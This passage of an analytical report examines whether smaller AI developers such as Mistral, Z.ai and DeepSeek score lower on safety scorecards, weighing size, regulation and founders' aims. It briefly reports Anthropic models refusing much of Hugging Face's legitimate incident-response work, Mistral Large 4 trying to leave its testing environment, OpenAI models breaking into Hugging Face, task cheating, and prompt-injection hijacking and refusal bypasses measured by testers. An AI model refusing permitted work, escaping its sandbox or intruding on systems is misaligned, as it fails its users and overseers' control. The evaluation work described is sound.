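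AI tools may reduce that work. On average, the AI agent that Wan and colleagues used missed information that people had found on eight of the 100 indicators for each company, but it found additional information on 13. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and experts had to check everything it returned. Still, a rater could use such an agent to make a first pass over Moonshot AI or Magic in much less time than the weeks the human search took. The agent would still find little about a company that doesn't publish much.

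### What two or three companies can show

The AI Safety Index covers three smaller developers, SaferAI covers two, AI Lab Watch one and METR's pilot none. One way to test whether results from such small groups are meaningful is to calculate how often the developers would rank this low by chance.

With xAI left out, the three smaller developers in the AI Safety Index came fifth, seventh and eighth out of eight. Only two of the 56 possible sets of three places are that low or lower, so a result this bad would happen about 4 per cent of the time if size had nothing to do with the grades. With xAI and the in-between companies left out of SaferAI's ratings, Magic and Cohere came last out of nine, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. In the Transparency Index, the four smaller developers came second, third, eighth and eleventh out of eleven, so their average place was sixth,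 exactly the middle.

So luck alone is unlikely to explain the low grades in the first two scorecards, even with only two or three smaller companies. But the calculation doesn't account for how the raters chose which companies to include, and it can't separate the effect of size from that of other traits the smaller companies share. For example, all three smaller companies in the AI Safety Index are based outside the United States and release open weights.

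The missing companies would need high scores to close the gap. The five largest companies in the AI Safety Index average 1.83 points and the three smaller ones 0.56. If the institute added Cohere and Magic, those two would need to average about 3.7, an A-, for the smaller group to match the larger one, while the top company, Anthropic, scored 2.66. If the institute added all 11 of the smaller developers it leaves out, they would need to average about 2.2, which is higher than Google DeepMind's score.

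Nothing known about those 11 companies suggests that they would do that well on the institute's criteria. Several have published no framework, and Safe Superintelligence has little on the public record to grade. Including them could easily change the size of the gap, and the ratings almost certainly miss good practice at one or two of them. But their omission probably doesn't explain why the gap exists, at least in ratings that reward published evidence.

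The sample is least useful for judging a smaller developer that nobody has rated, because the rated ones differ too much. Their scores in the Transparency Index alone range from 18 to 72. A bank considering a model from Reflection AI would learn almost nothing from the average score of the rated developers, and should ask the company for its test results.

Small samples are better for disproving general claims than for estimating how common something is. Magic's early framework is enough to show that a start-up can publish one on time, but we would need to look at many more companies to learn how often start-ups do so.

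## Whether company size explains the scores

Larger companies tend to get better grades on the AI Safety Index. Across its nine companies, the rank correlation between market value and score is between 0.68 and 0.82. But among the five American companies it is only 0.2, and several pairs of companies don't fit the pattern. Money and staff probably help, but a company's home country and its leaders' priorities seem to matter at least as much.

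### How big the nine companies are

The table gives a value for each company, dated as close as possible to June 2026, when the index stopped collecting evidence. A dash means no figure is firm enough to use.

| Company | Value | What the value covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Over $1 trillion | The parent, Alphabet | – |
| Meta | Over $1 trillion | The whole company | – |
| Anthropic | $965 billion (May 2026) | The company | 5,300 (September 2026) |
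| OpenAI | $852 billion (March 2026) | The company | About 4,500 (March 2026) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Hundreds of billions | The parent, Alibaba | – |
| xAI | $230 billion (before its merger) | The laboratory | – |
| Mistral | $20 billion (June 2026) | The company | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – |

Anthropic's valuation comes from a late May funding round that put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The figures for OpenAI, xAI and Mistral come from a weaker source, a software vendor's list called *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026*. The entries for Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are orders of magnitude, which are precise enough to rank the companies.

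xAI is the awkward one. SpaceX now owns it, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted. Most of what SpaceX does has nothing to do with chatbots, so the table uses xAI's own value. The same objection applies to Alphabet, which is why the choice between parent and laboratory needs testing.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI companies, counts only the staff of the main AI division for a company like Google. It warns that this makes comparisons with OpenAI inexact, because many OpenAI employees do support jobs that wouldn't count as AI staff at Google. It hasn't covered Alibaba because too little data is available. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* points out that DeepSeek is also difficult to assess because it isn't based somewhere with strong public reporting requirements.

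The two staff counts in the table come from better evidence. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* took Anthropic's count from the company's registration statement. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) repeated a Financial Times count for OpenAI, which came from unnamed sources. OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of the year.

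### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It ignores how far apart the companies are, which is useful here because an order is easier to establish than nine exact values. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

ρ (rho) is the correlation. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For each company, *d* is its rank by size minus its rank by score. Squaring *d* removes the minus signs and gives more weight to large differences. Σ means adding up the squares for all *n* companies.

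| Company | Rank by size | Rank by score | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 22, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 132/720 = 0.82.

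The order of the last three companies is a guess. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are probably all worth less than xAI, but it isn't clear which of them is worth most. The six possible orders give correlations from 0.68 to 0.82. The table above uses the order with the highest correlation, in which the best-scoring of the three is also the largest.

Other choices in the calculation give very different answers. Two of the rows below count xAI as part of SpaceX and assume that SpaceX is worth more than Anthropic but less than Alphabet, which would put xAI second or third.

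| Comparison | Companies | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 scores, as above | 9 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| xAI ranked as part of SpaceX | 9 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Without OpenAI and Anthropic | 7 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Winter 2025 scores, same size order | 8 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| American companies only | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| American companies, with xAI as part of SpaceX | 5 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't remove the correlation. The best-case correlation rises, because those two companies outscored Google and Meta, which are worth more. Among the remaining seven companies, Google and Meta rank at the top by both value and safety score, and DeepSeek and Mistral rank at the bottom. Z.ai is the main exception.

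The drop to 0.20 among American companies matters more. Google and Meta are the most valuable of the five but came third and fourth on safety, and only xAI has the same rank for value and safety. Under the same assumption about SpaceX, the more valuable American companies tended to score worse. So most of the overall correlation comes from the difference between American companies and the rest.

The grades also change more than the companies' sizes do. Using the same size order, the correlation between size and score is at most 0.45 for the eight companies the Future of Life Institute graded in December 2025, but up to 0.74 for the same eight on the summer scores. Much of the change comes from Meta overtaking xAI and Z.ai. Because the correlation can strengthen this much between two editions, it is not a firm basis for predicting the next edition's scores.

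### Counting staff instead of money

Too few laboratories have a reliable headcount to calculate the correlation between size and score exactly, but a lower limit can be calculated. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the three largest laboratories, though nobody has counted all nine in the same way. If they are, the correlation is at least 0.35, whatever the order of those three and even if the other six rank by size in exactly the reverse of their score order.

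If headcount had no relation to the scores of Meta, Alibaba, xAI and the three smaller developers, the correlation between headcount and scores across all nine companies would still average about 0.68. A high correlation would therefore show little more than that the three leaders have the most staff.

The better measure of size probably depends on what is being scored. A laboratory's own headcount should matter more for testing models, which takes specialists, while its parent's size should matter more for governance, because a subsidiary can use its parent's lawyers, hotlines and audit department.

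### What nine companies can establish

If company size and safety score were unrelated, a sample of nine companies would still show a correlation of 0.70 or more, in either direction, about one time in 20. The upper figure of 0.82 is above that threshold, and the lower figure of 0.68 is just below it. A standard approximation puts the plausible range around 0.82 at roughly 0.3 to 0.96, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

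Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the nine companies are independent draws from a larger population. The institute picked them for their capability and region, and the three Chinese companies follow the same national rules. A correlation also can't show whether size affects score, score affects size, or both result from something else, such as being an early American entrant with access to capital.

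Changes in individual companies' scores are a more direct check on whether companies improve as they grow. Anthropic's staff rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, but its index score barely changed between the last two editions. OpenAI was also hiring fast, and its score barely changed either. Both companies are well short of the top grade, so they had room to improve. Growth might still help a company with 50 engineers much more than one with 5,000.

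### Three pairs that don't fit

Alibaba and Z.ai are both Chinese, and Alibaba is a far larger business, yet their scores differ by 0.01. The Future of Life Institute advised both, in almost the same words, to publish a safety framework, do more than defer to regulators, and set up a whistleblower policy. It credited Alibaba with safety work in both the team that builds its Qwen models and the group's security team, and Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and building some safety research into its products. Alibaba's extra resources seem to have given it a second safety team without improving its grade.

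Little of Alibaba's wealth may reach the people who build Qwen. If so, the constraint on safety work would be how much Alibaba chooses to spend on it, not how much money the company has.

Anthropic and xAI are both young American companies with rich investors, but their scores are two full grade points apart. Anthropic was worth about four times as much as xAI before its merger, but xAI was worth more than ten times as much as Mistral and scored only 0.32 higher. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release, though a company worth $230 billion can afford both.

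Meta is worth more than Anthropic but scored half as high. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth between the two editions doesn't support size as an explanation either, because the company was already very large when it ranked sixth.

### Anthropic when it was small

Anthropic is most useful as a comparison in its early years. It published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it was about two and a half years old. Its staff grew from 85 in January to 300 that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. If growth was steady, it had somewhat over 200 people when the framework came out.

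Several smaller developers have since passed that age without publishing a framework. Mistral and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, had none in June 2026, and neither did Z.ai, founded in 2019. xAI, also founded in 2023, published its draft framework before it was two years old.

Staff numbers don't seem to prevent smaller developers from writing safety frameworks. Reflection AI, an American start-up that none of the main assessments covers, has grown to roughly 320 employees, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. If that figure is right, it has more people than Anthropic had in 2023, when Anthropic wrote the first such framework. Writing one is also easier now, because a company can copy from a dozen published frameworks and a template from METR.

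Cohere is a closer match, because Pasricha gave both companies' headcounts for the same time. Cohere had 275 employees to Anthropic's 300, yet its framework came out about a year and a half after Anthropic's. The big difference was funding, as Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, about 16 times Cohere's $435 million. This supports the view that funding matters more than headcount, since a company with less money has to put more of its people on products that sell.

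A lack of money is a weaker explanation for the scores of today's better-funded start-ups. *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026* reports that Mistral raised $3.5 billion in June 2026 alone, about half of what Anthropic had raised in total by late 2023. Writing a safety framework would cost a tiny fraction of that.

But Anthropic may be a misleading standard. People study it because it succeeded, and a start-up that used scarce staff time for safety policy in 2023 and then failed wouldn't appear in any comparison. Anthropic's example shows that a company of 200 to 300 people can write a framework, but not that a typical one could have done so without sacrificing other work. Its 2023 framework also wouldn't earn a good grade today.

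### Money and staff

The case that money explains the scores rests on the overall correlation, Cohere's slower start, and which safety work the smaller companies do least. SaferAI found the widest gap in the precautions companies promise, such as strong security, which are expensive. Richer companies can also buy expertise directly. Tetley reported that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose tools test and secure AI agents before release. Mistral or Cohere could use such tools as customers but would struggle to buy the company.

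Extra staff don't necessarily work on safety. OpenAI planned to put most of its new hires into product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the researchers may study safety, but the reported plan is mainly aimed at winning customers.

xAI fits this explanation worst. Its score fell sharply between the two editions, and by the end of that period its parent, SpaceX, was preparing to raise money from public investors. Alibaba is nearly as hard to explain. A reasonable reading is that a lack of money can prevent good safety work, while having money doesn't produce it.

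### The pressure of catching up

A company behind its rivals has reason to put all its resources into better models and postpone safety precautions. The index fits this explanation fairly well, since the three companies with the strongest records at the frontier also scored highest.

Competition also seems to affect the leaders. The Future of Life Institute found that some companies had weakened their pledges to pause by making them depend on what competitors do. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive said in 2026 that they would support slowing down, each wanted several well-funded companies in several countries to stop at the same time, and none offered to go first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's registration statement similarly. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI systems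 to improve their successors, and that it won't slow down alone.

Anthropic and Meta are poor fits for the idea that if leading companies loosen their commitments under pressure, those further behind should feel that pressure more. Bloomberg Law describes Anthropic as once seen as an underdog to OpenAI, yet it published a framework in 2023, three months before OpenAI did. Meta was behind the three leaders when its grade improved.

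### Closeness to the raters

Most of the organisations that grade these companies are American or British, as are many of their staff. Six of the institute's seven reviewers work in the United States, Canada or Britain, and the seventh, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. A company whose staff know the raters may write documents in the form the raters expect, and may be more willing to answer a survey. Four of the five companies that answered the 2026 survey are American.

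The Future of Life Institute accepts that its panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements. It includes summaries of Chinese law in the grading sheets to reduce this bias, and the panellists' low grades for Meta and xAI suggest little leniency towards American companies.

xAI is again the worst fit. It is American, has a testing agreement with CAISI and had answered the institute's survey in every earlier edition, but it finished below two Chinese companies. Tests of models' behaviour offer some independent evidence, since a model doesn't do better because its developer knows the tester. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating on tasks, as iAfrica reported, which matches the order at the top of the index.

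In the same tracker, closeness did not help NVIDIA. Gray Swan is developing 12 safety benchmarks with the company, yet one of NVIDIA's open models was the easiest to hijack with hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NVIDIA is also one of the world's richest companies, so the result counts against size as an explanation too.

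Familiarity with the raters probably affects the information sharing and governance grades, where survey answers fill gaps, but it is a poor explanation for the missing tests and frameworks at Mistral and DeepSeek.

### National regulation

The scores follow home country more closely than company size. The five American companies average 1.78, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral, the only European one, scores 0.33. Regulation would also explain the near tie between Alibaba and Z.ai, if Chinese rules set a common minimum and neither company went far beyond it.

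However, DeepSeek works under the same rules and scored about 0.4 lower than the other two. American companies also face broadly the same laws as one another, yet their scores run from 0.65 to 2.66, nearly the whole range of the index. Regulation may set a minimum, but other factors determine how far above it a company goes.

Mistral fits worst with the idea that regulation drives the grades. It came last, even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules anywhere. Part of the reason may be that European law requires companies to report more to the AI Office than to the public. The Commission's power to enforce the rules also began only after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. If Mistral's score doesn't rise in the next few editions, that idea will be much harder to defend.

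### Founders' purpose

The remaining explanation is that some companies, such as Anthropic, do more on safety because their founders wanted to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which its directors must balance against shareholders' profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors can't easily change the company's direction.

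Unlike size, this explanation accounts for why Anthropic wrote a framework when it had a few hundred staff and why it outscores companies worth more. It also fits Mistral, whose leaders are dismissive of frontier risk.

Anthropic's legal structure may do less for safety than it appears to. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Some of this is to be expected in a registration statement, which is written for investors, but Anthropic's weaker pause commitment also suggests that it is less willing to pay for safety.

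Elon Musk is the hardest case for this explanation. He has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade and endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow development, yet his company, xAI, got an F. Either his concern doesn't influence the people who release xAI's models, or he thinks the best protection is to build powerful AI before others do. In both cases, a founder's stated views are a poor guide to a company's practice.

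Explaining Anthropic's high scores by its concern for safety is circular if the scores are the evidence for that concern. Evidence from before the scores existed is better, and for Anthropic it is reasonably strong. The company published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul commitments and more than a year before the first index. Magic also published early, with far less money than Mistral has now. These two cases suggest that a small company can have a safety framework if its leaders want one, regardless of what it would cost to carry out.

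## Whether smaller developers differ in kind

Mistral argues that it came last in the AI Safety Index because it works differently from the companies at the top, not because it takes less care. That is a fair objection to some of the index's measures, such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no tests of its flagship model for dangerous abilities. Mistral could run and publish such tests without changing how it releases or sells its models.

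### Mistral's objection

Boursorama reported that Mistral told AFP the institute had designed its criteria for closed models. In a statement to Axios, Mistral described a "handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" as a risk, and said that open models outsiders can examine are the check on that power. If Mistral is right, companies score higher on the index for keeping the kind of control that Mistral considers dangerous.

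Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, went further in September, calling the American debate on AI safety a cover for the negligence of some of his competitors (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said companies need systems that can contain AI agents, and that Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor theirs. A day earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards.

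Mistral has also reported misbehavior by its own model, Mistral Large 4. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had expected and prevented this, according to Channel NewsAsia's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*.

Customers also have practical reasons to want a model they can run themselves. Stock said that customers in regulated industries such as finance and health care worry most about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Refusals can also do harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's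 models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

Other smaller developers make different arguments. Cohere's framework leaves out some severe risks on the grounds that the research is immature. Magic's framework postpones the most expensive tests until the company's models get closer to the frontier. Mistral can't easily justify a similar delay, because Mensch described the American laboratories' lead as "not extremely large" and expects his next model to narrow it considerably.

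### How long a lag excuses lighter testing

The best measurement of the lag is in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. It also ran the models on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", and then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

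| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Closest closed model on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older |

UK AISI trusts its results on the short tasks more than those on the simulated networks, because it has only a few networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The study covers only cyber skills and two Chinese models. For general ability, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data. Cohere's and Magic's models may be much further behind.

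A lag in capability does make some testing unnecessary. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model of similar cyber ability, had been out for four months, so Z.ai could reasonably rely on some of what outsiders had learned about it. But Z.ai couldn't rely on Anthropic's tests of safeguards, because each developer trains its own model to refuse. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

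The excuse is also temporary. If open models trail closed models by a few months, they will reach a dangerous level of ability a few months after closed models do, and their developers need thorough tests in place before then. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. A gap of four to seven months would bring open models to the same level between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match those jumps, and Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. Even so, a developer that trails by half a year has only months to prepare.

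A model can also trail its competitors overall but lead in one dangerous skill. The preview version of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind at least five Chinese open models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. On one of the firm's three cyber tests it scored 82 per cent, higher than every other model in the comparison. On another it scored 16 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that judged risk by the general index alone would have missed the model's strongest cyber skill.

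Three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on a coding test from 28 to 41 per cent between the preview and the full release, Nolan reported. Anyone who tested the preview for dangerous abilities would have needed to retest the model before Mistral published the weights.

### METR's draft for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies that want to match their testing to their models' abilities. A company that adopts it starts with cheap tests and counts as "pre-frontier" while its models meet three conditions:

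- They score below set levels on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- They score well below human experts and leading models on cheap tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
- The company hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

The company publishes its scores with every release and forecasts how much computing power would take a model past the limits. It reports to an outside auditor every three to six months.

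If a model fails any of these conditions, stricter rules apply immediately. The company must test what the model can do when someone makes a serious effort to misuse it, including by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks. The company repeats these tests every six months, or sooner if it trains a model with at least four times as much effective computing power. Before the company trains a leading model further, an outside organisation must approve its written case that doing so is safe. If the company can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it stops frontier development until it can.

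The early stage would cost a small company little and would address much of the criticism of Mistral and DeepSeek. Their customers could see from the published scores whether the models were still weak enough for light testing.

METR left the threshold values blank, and the reference scores come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By those scores, Z.ai and DeepSeek have almost certainly passed the early stage, because their models match closed ones from late 2025 or early 2026 on cyber tasks. If companies kept updating the reference scores to match the best current models, a developer that always trailed by six months would qualify for light testing forever, however dangerous its models became.

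The draft also has no rule about releasing weights. It requires safeguards, such as refusals or filters, strong enough to keep a dangerous model from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. A company that publishes its weights can't guarantee those safeguards, so a developer following the draft would probably have to keep such a model's weights private, though METR doesn't say so.

It isn't clear whether any company has adopted the draft. METR describes it on its website as illustrative only and names no adopter. Magic's framework has a similar trigger but predates the draft, which includes scores for OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. METR has also published an example for frontier developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. Smaller developers therefore have free text to start from, whether they are behind the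 frontier or close to it.

### What openness lets outsiders check

Openness does make some scrutiny easier. Outsiders can study a model's internal workings, which some of UK AISI's research requires, and the developer can't change the model between tests. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Mistral's models would play almost any character, good or evil. Several open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba did the same, so the weakness isn't confined to smaller developers. The post also reported that Mistral's recent models refused harmful requests more reliably than its older ones, though the check used only 30 prompts.

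Weights alone reveal less about a model than Mistral's argument implies. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concluded that their release revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws, and that independent benchmarks were more informative. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares how open AI models are, judged that the Mistral 3 family failed to set a new standard for openness.

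The larger problem is that most outside scrutiny starts after release, when an open-weight developer can no longer act on it. The developer of a closed model can still improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, but UK AISI warns that open-weight developers lose these options permanently. Refusals are also a weak barrier. UK AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of cyber tasks by asking again a few times. The model is also cheap to misuse. On tasks that it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

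Mistral reports that, in its own testing, the released version of Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi K3, 87 for GLM-5.3, 84 for an open model from Google and 51 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. Such figures therefore guarantee little, because benchmarks of openly malicious prompts can miss what a model will do when someone gives it a hacking task.

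Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index that is closer to what Mistral wants. It scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, and on whether their refusals hold up against common tricks. The index can show whether a model refuses too much, which Mistral considers a serious fault of closed models, but not what a model would do after someone had trained the refusals out of it.

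### Which precautions customers can take

Mistral's claim that customers can build their own controls is true of some precautions. This table shows who can take each precaution when a developer publishes its model's weights.

| Precaution | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | The customer, for its own copy |
| Monitor agents and limit the tools they can use | The customer, for its own copy |
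| Decide which staff may use the model | The customer, for its own copy |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | The developer or the customer |
| Keep dangerous material out of the original training data | The developer |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | The developer, or outsiders to whom it gives early access |
| Protect the weights before release | The developer |
| Decide not to publish the weights | The developer |
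| Withdraw every copy after release | Nobody |

Mistral helps customers with their share of the safety work. It offers monitoring tools, and in August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens content for safety. A bank could use both to protect its staff and clients. Precautions that protect everyone else, such as the victims of a criminal who runs another copy of the model the bank uses, depend mostly on the developer.

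Customers also need to know which controls are missing. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language published a test of 60 models' resistance to Russian propaganda, using 75 questions in three languages. Mistral's best model came 47th, according to The Insider's *ИИ Mistral, которому Европа доверяет как альтернативе американскому, провалил тест на устойчивость*, a summary of a Financial Times story. Mistral replied that the researchers had tested the models before customers tuned them. That may be a fair objection to the ranking, but a ministry that bought the model would need those results to know what to tune.

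Many customers use Mistral's models through a hosted service, where the argument about downloaded weights doesn't apply. Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025) described a study of two Mistral models, one accessed through Amazon's cloud and the other through Mistral. The researchers found the larger model 60 times as likely as models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce child sexual exploitation material. The study is old by industry standards, but the safeguards it tested were weak before any customer had changed them.

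The law could settle who is responsible, but it hasn't yet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as an open question whether developers or buyers should be accountable for AI systems.

### Lag or difference in kind, measure by measure

If smaller developers lag the largest companies, they should score lower on nearly every measure and close the gap as they grow, whereas a difference in kind should produce mixed results. In the table, "neither" means the result fits both explanations equally well or has a more likely cause than either.

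| Measure | Result for smaller developers | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, risk assessment | All three failed | Lag |
| AI Safety Index, current harms | Z.ai beat Meta, but Mistral failed | Neither |
| AI Safety Index, existential safety | All three failed, as did Meta and Alibaba | Neither |
| Preventing the removal of safeguards | The three in the index can't, because they publish their weights | Difference in kind |
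| SaferAI's framework scores | Lower averages in all four dimensions | Lag |
| Publishing a framework | Magic and Cohere published on time, but Mistral and Z.ai hadn't by June 2026 | Neither |
| METR's nine framework elements | Magic has nearly as many as Amazon, and Cohere lacks many of the same ones as NVIDIA | Difference in kind |
| Refusing sensitive biology questions | GLM-5.2 did worse than American models | Lag |
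| Transparency Index | Writer and AI21 Labs beat OpenAI, while Mistral and DeepSeek trailed it | Difference in kind |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Lower overall, though Cohere tied OpenAI on public reporting | Lag |
| Agreements with CAISI | None announced | Neither |
| Change between index editions | The gap widened | Neither |

Some of these labels are debatable. Z.ai's current harms result is more likely due to its small user base and China's labelling rules than to its approach to safety, even though it looks like a difference in kind. The lack of agreements with CAISI probably reflects whom the government chose to test. Frameworks are harder to classify, because two smaller developers published theirs on time and most of the rest haven't published one at all. If smaller developers were simply slower, most would have published late.

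The results that suggest smaller developers lag mostly concern severe risks, while those that suggest they differ in kind mostly concern disclosure and how companies release their models. SaferAI's scores are the clearest evidence of a lag, because the gap is widest in the most expensive precautions. A lag also implies that smaller developers are catching up, but these results show only that they are behind. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has scored them often enough to show a trend.

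Of the smaller developers, Mistral looks least like a company that is merely behind and will catch up as it grows. Its Transparency Index score fell as it grew, when disclosure should have become easier, and it still had no published safety framework when it raised billions of dollars in June 2026. Its leaders' choices explain this better than a shortage of money or staff.

Openness may also explain some results better than size does. iAfrica reported that one of the weakest open models on Gray Swan's tracker came from NVIDIA, a large company. Comparing open models from large and small developers would separate the two effects, but few raters have done so.

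### When the business model removes the work

A developer that differs in kind can still fall short on safety, because a company can choose a business model that makes safety work optional. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't have to monitor downloaded copies for misuse, ban criminals from using them or repair their safeguards. If it also expects customers to add their own controls, it can employ fewer people to build them. Mistral's customers may have good reasons to want this arrangement, but it also lowers Mistral's costs and leaves more of the risk with people who never agreed to it. In that case, the AI Safety Index is right to mark Mistral down for the missing precautions, even though Mistral deliberately chose this model.

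Closed models can also harm people outside the company that develops them. A company that keeps its weights private can cut off a hospital without warning, or refuse to help a security team in the middle of an attack. These failures count for little in the index. UK AISI describes the benefits of open weights as real and the risk of misuse as irreversible.

One way to judge whether a company has simply chosen a different approach is to see whether it does more of the work that its approach makes more important. An open-weight developer can't fix a model after release, so it should test more thoroughly beforehand than a closed developer. Mistral has done some of this testing, although it had already promised to release Large 4's weights. It said it refined the model after early tests with governments and companies, according to UA.News' *Mistral releases Large 4 cybersecurity model*.

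Developers that sell to businesses could pass a similar test by giving customers audits and detailed safety results. AI21 Labs comes closest, because it published its risk tests at launch. Cohere has a low SaferAI score for governance, which covers outside audits. This suggests that its public commitments don't make up for its narrow list of risks, though it may share more with customers privately.
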